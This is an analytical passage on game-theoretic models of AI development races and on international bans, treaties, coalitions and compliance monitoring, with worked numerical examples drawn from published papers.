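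Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But its system also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

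s = µ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams racing to build AI, where the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of µ/(n*e*), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here n is the number of teams, µ is the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety, and *e* is the enmity between teams. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so competition creates all of the danger. Either halving the enmity or doubling µ would bring both teams back to complete safety.

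### What rivals know about each other

The next table gives the probability of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
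| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because a strong team can expect to win without them. A disaster can then happen only if every team is weak, because otherwise a strong team would win. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Its safety level is the gap between them divided by the enmity *e*, so with an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%.

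The table only partly supports Armstrong and colleagues' summary of their result, which warns that more knowledge brings more danger. Complete ignorance is always safest, but in the third row the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The researchers acknowledge such cases in the paper's discussion.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their two states win with a probability that depends on the gap between their scores and on the decisiveness of the race, *m*. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning, and at *m* = 50 it gives 99%. (Roussel and colleagues' σ is the inverse of *m*, so their baseline corresponds to *m* = 10.)

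More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then improves the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. When two states know they are equally capable, luck sharply reduces what either can gain by sacrificing safety, so both become more careful. When capabilities are private, the eventual winner tends to be well ahead, so a little luck changes its chances much less.

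Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical races. In 1957, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles in bulk. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried its own programme. This fits the prediction that a state will take risks if it thinks it is weak but can't see its rival's true strength. By 1961, Washington had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. But the American force grew to more than 1,000 by 1965, so the fear of being behind can't explain most of the build-up, which came after the United States had discovered its mistake.

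The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is a better example of a close, public race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he raised that priority once the launch showed what the Soviet Union could do. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases show states speeding up, but not how much safety they gave up to do so.

How a state behaves when it knows it is behind also depends on how hostile it is to its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is not very capable, the weaker state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of this work, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous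 when hostility is high. The most pressure on a ban may therefore come from a state that is behind and regards its rival's victory as intolerable.

### More rivals, and the most reckless one

Armstrong and colleagues' formula also implies that each team takes more risks as the number of teams grows. A team's lack of precautions does harm only if that team wins, and a team with many rivals rarely wins. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

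Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that having two competitors is usually worse than having any other number. In the model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

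A player whose rules are stricter than the loosest player's can relax them to that level without adding any danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they therefore all choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others. How strict that level can be depends only on the player who values victory most. The two governments at the end of the previous section are in this situation, so the cautious one ends up with the other's safety standards.

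Polborn measures the value of victory against the loss from a catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life. For someone with that view, victory is worth nothing compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Yet Compton later agreed to proceed if the chance of destroying the earth was below about three in a million, a figure whose precision Polborn calls "pure fantasy".

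The next table shows the risk in the safest equilibrium of Polborn's worked example. The example assumes that risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, and that the player who most wants to win values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe.

| Chance that one of two players wins with a 10% stronger technology | Risk with two players | Risk with five players |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 7% | 4% |
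| 95% | 42% | 32% |

Even players who care much more about survival than victory will thus accept a high risk if a small technical lead decides the contest. Adding players reduces the risk because loosening the rules a little is less likely to put a player ahead of all its rivals, but is just as dangerous for that player. Polborn proves that adding players has this effect when they value victory no more than they fear catastrophe.

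In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, overall safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. They find that the more the loser's choices matter to safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, since each state can leave some of the precautions to the other. Polborn's players can't do this, because one careless player is enough to cause a catastrophe.

His model suggests that a ban would be hard to sustain. If every player keeps to a completely safe level, the player keenest to win can loosen its rules slightly and improve its chances while adding almost no danger. No completely safe level is therefore an equilibrium unless something outside the game punishes the first player to loosen its rules. This conclusion depends on danger starting at zero and rising smoothly. If even the first project carried a substantial risk, as it does in some of the cases in the previous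 section, that risk would give players a reason not to loosen their rules.

Maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium in Polborn's model, because one player's restraint alone does not reduce the risk. He notes that this equilibrium disappears if players move in turn and can see earlier moves. A state that publicly tightens its rules first might then lead its rivals to the safest equilibrium, though that equilibrium still carries some risk.

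### Racing when somebody is certain to win

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each have only two options: baseline development of AGI, or accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both countries choose the same option, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Any acceleration reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

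If the rival stays on the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also brings on the cost *c*. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear *c* in any case, so accelerating is better whenever *A* is larger than *B*. Acceleration is therefore the dominant strategy exactly when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, the left side is 1.8. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 1.8, despite the costs of racing, and a stag hunt if *c* is above 1.8. The prisoner's dilemma in the report's title is one of two possible results, and the report does not estimate which applies to the United States and China.

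The model gives each country two paths, and neither is a ban. Its cooperative outcome is joint cautious development, in which one country still builds AGI and the model adds no catastrophe cost. An analysis of prohibition would need a third choice and a payoff for a world without AGI. The result that acceleration beats the baseline doesn't show whether either country would prefer that world to both paths.

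Staying on the baseline also can't be a dominant strategy in the model, because *c* is assumed to be the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues say future work could change this assumption. If a second accelerating country added a further cost, staying on the baseline would be dominant once *c* and the added cost each exceeded 1.8. Gan's two conditions for a dominant ban have the same form.

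In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Until it arrives, they earn interim returns: *C* each if both stay on the baseline, *D* each if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to one path until the end, mutual baseline development is stable when

[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

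With *c* = 1, the same numbers made the single-round game a prisoner's dilemma. If the game is repeated and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable when its payoff per round is at least 0.09 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, the difference must be at least 0.8. Abraham and colleagues conclude that distant AGI makes cooperation easier, but this holds only if caution has the higher payoff before AGI arrives. Where faster developers sell better products, *F* may exceed *C*, and a long wait then gives a country more reason to accelerate.

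Cooperation can survive even then if countries respond to each other's choices. Suppose both stay on the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Let *C* be 0.3, *D* 0.1 and *F* 0.5. A country that accelerates gains 0.2 in the first round and then loses 0.2 in every later round before AGI arrives. With the other values unchanged, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 55%. That chance is constant in the model but would probably rise in a real race as the work advanced. An agreement that was stable early on could fail when AGI seemed close, and governments that foresaw this might abandon it sooner.

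### Whether a shared catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that fear of an accident that would ruin every state gives no state a reason to wait. He starts from real options theory, the branch of finance that studies investments a firm can postpone. Great uncertainty normally makes waiting worthwhile, yet the United States and China are speeding up their work on AGI. Tan explains this with a race in which the first state to deploy, the leader, gets most of the benefit, but both states lose *D* if there is a failure.

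In his formulas, *V* is the value of AGI, *S* is the follower's share of it, *I* is the cost of the investment, and π is the probability that the system is safe.

| State | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Leader | (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I |
| Follower | SπV − (1 − π)D |

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both rows, so it cancels when Tan sets the payoffs equal to find the point at which a state would rather lead than follow. A state therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is. Judged on its own, deployment is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because states there deploy a system they expect to leave them worse off.

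For example, if *I* is 1, π is 80%, *S* is 0 and *D* is 20, the two thresholds are 1.25 and 6.25. If *V* is 3, a state expects a payoff of −2.6 from deploying and −4 from letting its rival deploy, so it deploys.

The algebra is correct, but it leaves out mutual restraint. It compares deploying only with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and with the same safety. Suppose instead that both states can hold back, and that each gets 0 if they do. A state that waits then has an expected payoff of −4 times the probability that its rival deploys, and waiting is better than deploying if that probability is below 65%. If *D* rises from 20 to 100, the threshold rises to 93%, so the size of the catastrophe does affect the decision.

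Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where greater harm from war does make a first strike less attractive. But in his nuclear example he gives waiting a payoff of 0 because he assumes the threat of retaliation preserves the peace. His formulas for the two cases differ because he expects a nuclear rival to hold back and an AGI rival to go ahead. If a government were certain that its enemy was about to launch a ruinous nuclear war, the harm would cancel out of that decision too, since the government would suffer it whether or not it struck first.

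The cancellation also fails if one state's restraint makes the other's system safer. In Tan's model, safety improves with the time spent on research. A rival that no longer fears losing might wait until its system was 90% safe instead of 80%. In the example, the state that held back would then expect a payoff of −2, better than the −2.6 from deploying first. The states don't need an agreement for this to happen, but the rival must use the extra time for safety.

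Tan himself relaxes the assumption of equal safety, but in the opposite direction. If a state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, a larger *D* gives it more reason to hurry. He calls this perceived safety advantage the "saviour premium". If both states believe their own system would be safer, both will race harder the more they fear a disaster, although at least one of them is wrong.

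He also concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself. Both conclusions assume that each state treats its rival's deployment as unavoidable. The argument holds for a government that does, and warnings of catastrophe would not change its choice. That government would need evidence that its rival might stop.

Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. If the leader and the follower shared the benefits equally, nobody would gain by going first. Alternatively, the leader could be held privately liable for failure. Tan's printed formula sets the required liability at zero when the winner takes everything, but his equations imply that it would have to equal all of *D*. Nobody could collect that sum after a global catastrophe, so the developer would have to post it in advance.

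### When rivals can see and answer a slowdown

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides a more complete test, because its competitors can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The players are two profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

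The catastrophe is fully shared, as in Tan's model, but its likelihood still determines what the firms do. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race as an effective hazard, a constant rate of disaster that would make racing from a safe starting point equally valuable. They call development that keeps to the speed of safety research "pacing".

| Effective hazard | What can last | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
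|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

Two firms that slow down together lose only the growth they would have shared, but a firm that slows down alone also lets its rival catch up. The hazard must therefore be higher to make a firm slow down while its rival races than to keep both firms slow. Between those two levels, both firms may prefer to slow down together and still race, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour slowing down.

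These firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to society, as a government presumably would. Pacing still lets the technology advance, while a permanent ban would require states to give up all further growth, so a ban would face more pressure than the pacing in this model.

Secrecy also has a different effect in this model than in *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. For some levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if this delay is short enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related two-firm model, firms likewise push the technology further into danger when they learn about their rival more slowly, although competition leads them some way into danger even when each firm sees everything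 immediately.

The two sets of results concern different kinds of knowledge. A race already under way can intensify when one side learns that its rival is almost level, whereas quick detection of a broken agreement helps prevent a race from starting. Inspectors under a ban could report whether forbidden work was going on without revealing how capable each side was when it stopped.

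## How many states must join for a ban to hold

When a state has more than one rival, some may ban the technology while others permit it, and its government has to judge how many must join before its own ban makes sense. Schelling (1973) worked out the general form of this problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He began with a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but went without one because the other players did. The player said nobody would mind if the league required helmets.

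Schelling studies choices between two options in which each player's result depends only on how many others choose each one. A small group may be better off holding back together than if nobody held back, even though each member would gain by leaving. If the group is larger, holding back can sometimes become each player's best choice, and the remaining players then join.

### Ten states and one shared danger

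The following example uses invented numbers and is not Schelling's. Ten states could each develop a hazardous technology. Each project independently has a probability *h* of 10% of causing a catastrophe, which would cost every state *L* = 100. A state that permits the technology gains *g*. If *k* other states permit it, the chance that none of their projects causes a catastrophe is (1 − h)^k. The state's own project adds to the danger only in that case, so a ban is the better choice if

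g < Lh(1 − h)^k

The right side is 10 if no other state permits and about 3.9 if all nine others do. A ban is dominant when the gain is below 3.9. Between 3.9 and 10, the game is a ten-player stag hunt, in which a universal ban and universal development are both equilibria. Above 10, permitting is dominant, although all ten states prefer a universal ban to universal development if the gain is below 65.

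Each extra developer weakens the case for restraint because the catastrophe can happen only once. A state's own project adds 10 percentage points of risk if no other state has one. If four other states have one, it adds only 6.6 points, since one of theirs may cause the catastrophe anyway.

At a gain of 6, a state does better to ban if at most four others permit. If six states ban, none of them gains by leaving, even without penalties, and the other four do better to join. If only four ban, each of them does better to leave, and the ban collapses. If five ban, a member would leave but an outsider would join, so the result depends on who moves first. If all ten permit, the chance of catastrophe is 65%, and each state's expected payoff is −59 instead of 0.

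In a footnote, Schelling asks whether nuclear weapons might fit this pattern. If nations hide their weapons, none knows which side of the tipping point it is on. He suggests that reliable checks could help even if nobody could prohibit the weapons. In the example, if a state cannot see what the others are doing but thinks each has the same independent chance of banning, it should ban if that chance is above 45%.

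The tipping point also depends on how many states could develop the technology. At a gain of 6, a ban is dominant if there are only five such states. With ten states, six must ban for the ban to hold, and with twenty, sixteen must. In each case, the ban can hold with up to four states outside it. Schelling describes a harbour that clogs if more than 40 vessels use it at once. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, the harbour stays clear. With 120 owners, all of them would have to agree.

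### Bans that one holdout can ruin

The table shows the gain below which a state should ban, for three levels of danger.

| Risk from each project | No other state permits | One permits | Four permit | Nine permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a gain of 20 and a 10% risk, a state would permit the technology regardless of what other states did. At a 50% risk, it would ban the technology if at most one other state permitted it, and at 100%, only if no other state did. Greater danger thus gives states a stronger reason to keep a complete ban, but a weaker reason to keep a ban with several holdouts.

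People who expect any superintelligence to escape control place the technology in the bottom row. No state can free-ride on a ban in that case, because a state that leaves brings on the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. But the ban holds only if every state complies. If each of nine other states independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all nine comply is 63%. That is high enough to make complying worthwhile for a state that would gain 20 from permitting the technology, but not for one that would gain 70.

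An incomplete ban is still useful when each project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If nine of ten states join the ban and the tenth goes ahead, the chance of catastrophe falls from 65% to 10%. The tenth state also benefits from this protection, so it has less reason to join.

Autonomous weapons may need a different formula, since more than one can malfunction and the harms can add up. If each state that develops them does 10 units of harm to every state, including itself, whatever the others do, then a state's own restraint is always worth 10 to it, and there is no tipping point. A ban is dominant if the gain from developing is below 10, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is between 10 and 100.

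### Why coalitions stay small

When each state does better by permitting a dangerous AI technology whatever the others do, states need a treaty to sustain a ban. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that, without a higher authority to enforce it, a treaty must be self-enforcing. Each party must prefer to stay in, and the others must be willing to carry out their threats if it leaves. Barrett writes mainly about environmental treaties, but the same constraint applies to a ban on AI.

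The ten-state example, with a gain of 20 and a risk of 10% per project, shows how this limits membership. States first decide whether to join, and the members then decide together whether to ban. Four members would not ban, because that would leave each with −47, compared with −45 if all ten states permitted. Five members would ban, since each would then get −41. If one of the five left, the other four would drop the ban, so all five have a reason to stay. A sixth state has no reason to join, because the five will ban without it and it gets −21 by staying out but −34 by joining.

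The next table repeats the calculation for other gains. Without any ban, the risk of catastrophe is 65%.

| Gain from permitting | Benefit to each state of a universal ban | States in the stable coalition | Remaining risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 53 | 3 | 52% |
| 20 | 45 | 5 | 41% |
| 40 | 25 | 8 | 19% |
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 0% |

All ten states join only in the last row, where they benefit least from a universal ban. When a ban is very valuable, a few states will keep it even if others leave, so those that leave face no penalty. When it is barely worthwhile, even nine states would give it up if the tenth left, so all ten must join to get any ban.

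*A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999) proves a similar result for a simpler prisoner's dilemma. A self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only if they gain little from cooperating. The largest group that can cooperate fully depends on the problem, and can range from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. Both models in Barrett's earlier *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) indicate that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

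Repeated dealings do not remove this limit. In theory, patient states can deter any breach by threatening to end all cooperation. Barrett objects that after a breach, states may do better to renegotiate and resume cooperation than to carry out the threat, and a state tempted to cheat knows this. He finds that with three or more states, it may be impossible to design a treaty that survives renegotiation and still achieves full cooperation.

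Models in which countries choose how far to cut emissions give even smaller coalitions. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) works through a standard model in which at most three countries join. In a coalition of four, a member's payoff is 4.5 if it stays and 6 if it leaves. In a coalition of three, it gets 2 whether it stays or leaves. When a member leaves, the others cut emissions a little less, which is too mild a penalty to keep a fourth country in. States that share an all-or-nothing ban can impose a harsher penalty by dropping the ban altogether, so the coalitions in the table can be larger.

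Harstad notes that real treaties often have far more members than the models predict, and Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus that coalitions will be small rests on examples with particular formulas. Barrett offers another explanation for large memberships: a treaty may attract every state because it requires too little of them. Every government could likewise join a ban on superintelligence if it defined the term so narrowly that nobody had to stop work.

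### Entry clauses, trade measures and payments

Many environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined. At a gain of 6, a clause requiring six members would protect the first states to sign, because none would have to ban until six had joined. At a gain of 20, negotiators might instead require all ten. Each state would join if it believed that holding out would end the ban, because it would get 0 by joining and −45 if the treaty lapsed. But if one state held out, the other nine would still ban, because they would get −10 by doing so and −45 otherwise. A state that expected this could stay out and get 10. A minimum of five avoids this problem, because if only four states were left, they would drop the ban.

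Barrett explains that if members of a ban restrict trade with non-members, every state may prefer to join once enough others have, even though the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each banning state imposes a trade loss of 2 on each permitting state. At a gain of 20, a state facing nine banning states would come out 10 ahead by permitting, before trade losses, but would lose 18 in trade. It would ban if at least seven others did.

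Such a threat must also be credible, even though trade restrictions hurt the states that impose them. In Barrett's account, the threat in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals was credible mainly because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty, and restricting trade protected them against that. Banning states might have a similar motive to restrict trade if an AI ban drove companies and researchers to states without one. Barrett thinks trade measures would suit climate policy less well, because producing almost anything causes emissions, so the restrictions would have to cover almost all trade. Restrictions on AI chips would be much narrower than restrictions on every product made with the help of AI.

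Payments can persuade a state that cares less about the danger to join a ban. Suppose nine states each have a gain of 6 and the tenth has a gain of 20. If the nine ban, the tenth is 10 better off permitting, but its project harms each of the others by 10, or 90 in all. If they paid it 11 to ban, little more than 1 each, all ten would be better off. However, each of the nine would rather let the others pay. Barrett argues that the payments in the Montreal Protocol likewise changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their emissions to getting them to pay poor countries. He concludes that payments alone have almost no effect on what a self-enforcing treaty can sustain, but that they can make threats against outsiders fairer.

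Harstad adds that the length of an agreement can affect who joins. If an expected member stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement and wait for that country to join later. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has already invested can expect a tougher target in the next round. The lower investment also hurts the country that stayed out, so it has more reason to join from the start. A short AI moratorium might have a similar drawback, since governments would keep their research teams and chips ready for when it expired.

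### Known and unknown danger points

States find it easier to hold back if they know exactly where the danger begins. Suppose catastrophe is certain once four states develop the technology and impossible before that. The gain is again 20 and the loss 100. If three states are developing it, a fourth would gain 20 and lose 100, so it bans. The states still have to settle which three may go ahead, but after that none gains by changing its choice. (They could also all end up permitting, because once four others have gone ahead, restraint by one more state changes nothing.)

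Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to be any number of developers from one to ten. Each additional developer then adds a 10% chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 10, which is less than its gain of 20. Permitting becomes the dominant strategy, so all ten states go ahead and catastrophe is certain. If scientists could narrow the danger point to between four and seven developers, the fourth through seventh developers would each add an expected loss of 25, more than the gain of 20, and the states would stop at three again.

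Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, concludes that a treaty can easily coordinate countries' behaviour if they know the threshold for climate catastrophe and would gain a lot by avoiding it. Coordination normally fails when the threshold is uncertain, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* supports both findings about uncertainty with experiments. Later experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg show that behaviour changes sharply around the level of uncertainty at which theory predicts coordination will fail.

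The danger point for AI is more likely to be a level of capability than a number of developers, and governments do not know where it lies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous system, and therefore proposes a cautious legal limit. A legal limit defines a breach, but it does not create the incentive that a known danger point would. A state that goes slightly over the limit adds only slightly to the danger, so the treaty still needs some way to deter it. In these models, finding the danger point would strengthen a ban more than showing that a catastrophe would be even worse than people think.

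### How many states could build it

Few states can train the most advanced AI systems today, because training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier development. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take.

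Several trends could increase the number of capable states. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing, chips may spread, and supply-chain bottlenecks may ease. Open models, which anyone can download, give newcomers a starting point they did not have to pay for. If the ten-state example with a gain of 6 had only five capable states, each would keep a ban even if no other state did, but with twenty capable states a ban would need sixteen members. Governments that want a ban therefore have a reason to agree on one early.

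Alliances can reduce the number of separate decisions. Schelling shows that when two coalitions of equal size each decide as a bloc, the many-player dilemma can become harmony, a stag hunt, chicken or a two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the ten-state example with a gain of 20, each state acting alone would permit, but if the states formed two blocs of five, a ban would be dominant for both blocs. Each member would get 0 from its bloc's ban rather than −21 from permitting if the other bloc banned, and −41 rather than −45 if the other bloc permitted. The result changes because a bloc's members all benefit from stopping five projects at once, whereas most of the benefit of one state's restraint goes to other states. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would work this way only if each could stop its partners from developing the technology, and those partners would still be tempted to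 free-ride.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

States that lead in a technology can also offer to share its benefits with states that stay out of the race. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps share that technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons.

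In the model, a leader and a laggard choose in each period whether to do research. Research can produce useful discoveries but also cause accidents that harm both states. At some unknown point, a discovery brings "transformative AI", which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. The two states can strike a bargain in which the laggard does no research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes permanently. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader is certain to come first, and both face fewer accidents because only one is doing research.

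Whether the leader and the laggard keep to the bargain depends on the gap between them. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out, sometimes even if the leader shares nothing. If those advances are worth more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, unless the leader offers it something better. The leader may then share only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the laggard will accept only if it is far enough behind that it would rather not race. In one of the draft's examples, the bargain works when the gap is two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader prefers not to share. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, the bargain fails whatever the gap.

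Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager lower the cost of losing the race in the same example, the leader has less to fear from the laggard and will not share, however large or small the gap between them. Bargains in this middle range also require that discoveries come often enough and that each is unlikely to bring transformative AI.

Paying a lagging state not to race can work less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that accepts payments and does no research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard foresees this, it will start racing before the payments stop, or refuse the deal. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the gap stays constant, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race. But Stafford and Trager find that in some other cases payments work and sharing does not.

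The bargain can sometimes hold even when one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but may choose not to if transformative AI is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree on a fixed schedule for sharing them. This works under some conditions, but the deal can break down if the leader is unlucky and has no discoveries left to share, because the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. Each version hides only one side's behaviour, so neither shows that the bargain would hold if both sides could cheat unseen.

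Under this bargain only the laggard stops developing the technology, so it is not a ban. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban may be better for humanity for the most dangerous technologies. But if the leader stopped too, it would eventually run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard would have less to lose by breaking the agreement. The leader could instead let the laggard use its existing systems remotely without learning how they work, an arrangement Stafford and Trager mention only in passing. The leader could withdraw this access after a breach, and it would not have to share knowledge that would help another state build the banned technology.

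## How much monitoring a ban needs

A state that bans a dangerous technology usually wants to know whether its rivals have done the same, but what it needs from monitoring depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would break a ban if it could do so undetected. Monitoring must therefore make detection likely enough that a state's expected loss from being caught exceeds its gain from cheating.

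In a stag hunt, monitoring only has to make a state confident enough that its rival is complying. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with equal rivals and a catastrophe cost of 2, a state had to be 79% sure of its rival's compliance before a pause was its better choice. Suppose a government is 60% sure and sends inspectors who would catch a violation two times in three. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 82%, and it keeps the ban. A clean report would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, and in chicken it would make a breach more attractive.

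If banning is the dominant strategy for every state, compliance needs no monitoring. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) leaves this case out of its model because a state that would not arm anyway needs no deal. But governments can't observe each other's payoffs, so a state that would ban the technology regardless may still want inspections so that it can prepare for a rival that would not.

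### Detection in time

In game theory, the contest between an inspector and a state that may cheat is called an inspection game. Gan traces his model to this literature and cites *Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 book by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. He says the book covers guaranteed detection, the timeliness of inspection, and deterrence.

A simple case shows how detection deters. Compared with complying, a state gains *g* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *b* if inspectors catch it. If *q* is the probability of detection, the state complies when

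q ≥ g / (g + b)

If a state would lose three times as much by being caught violating the ban as it would gain by getting away with it, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the loss would only equal the gain, the chance has to be 50%.

A discovery also has to come while the other side can still respond. Suppose inspectors make findings at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, and the other side has *w* months to respond. The chance of at least one finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance depends only on the product of *m* and *w*, so a state with half as long to respond needs findings twice as often for the same chance. American officials preparing for the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons made a similar distinction. Their 1989 assessment, which Gan cites, treated collecting information, judging how much a breach matters and having countermeasures ready as separate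 tasks.

### What deterrence costs in Gan's game

Gan adds the cost of monitoring to the inspection game. The leading state proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then privately decides whether to pause or advance. If only one advances, inspectors may discover it, and if they do so within the response window, the other state can resume its own work.

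With Gan's illustrative values, a state gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. A state that breaks out and gets caught ends up in the race, with 1.0. It therefore complies if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Solving this for *m* gives the required rate of findings:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

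With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation and would have a 32% chance of finding it within the window. That is enough to deter a breakout because a successful one raises the payoff only 0.7 above that of complying, while a failed one lowers it by 1.5.

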